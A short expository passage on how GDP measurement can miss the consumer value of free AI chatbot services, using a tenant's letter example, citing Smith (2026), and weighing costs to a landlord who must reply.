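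GDP can miss the benefits of free services. If a chatbot drafts a letter that a tenant would otherwise have paid a lawyer $300 to write, GDP may fall by $300 even though the tenant has the same letter and more money. If the tenant couldn't have afforded the lawyer, GDP doesn't change, and the benefit may be even larger. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, cites studies that found large gains to consumers from online shopping and to households from good internet access. Smith also recalls the economist Paul Krugman's 1998 prediction that the internet would matter no more to the economy than the fax machine.

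A forecaster who counts the benefit to a tenant of a free letter written by a chatbot also has to count what the letter costs the landlord, who may have to pay a lawyer $500 for a reply. That may be money well spent if the tenant is right about the broken boiler. If the chatbot's advice led the tenant to make a hopeless claim, the forecast should subtract the $500.
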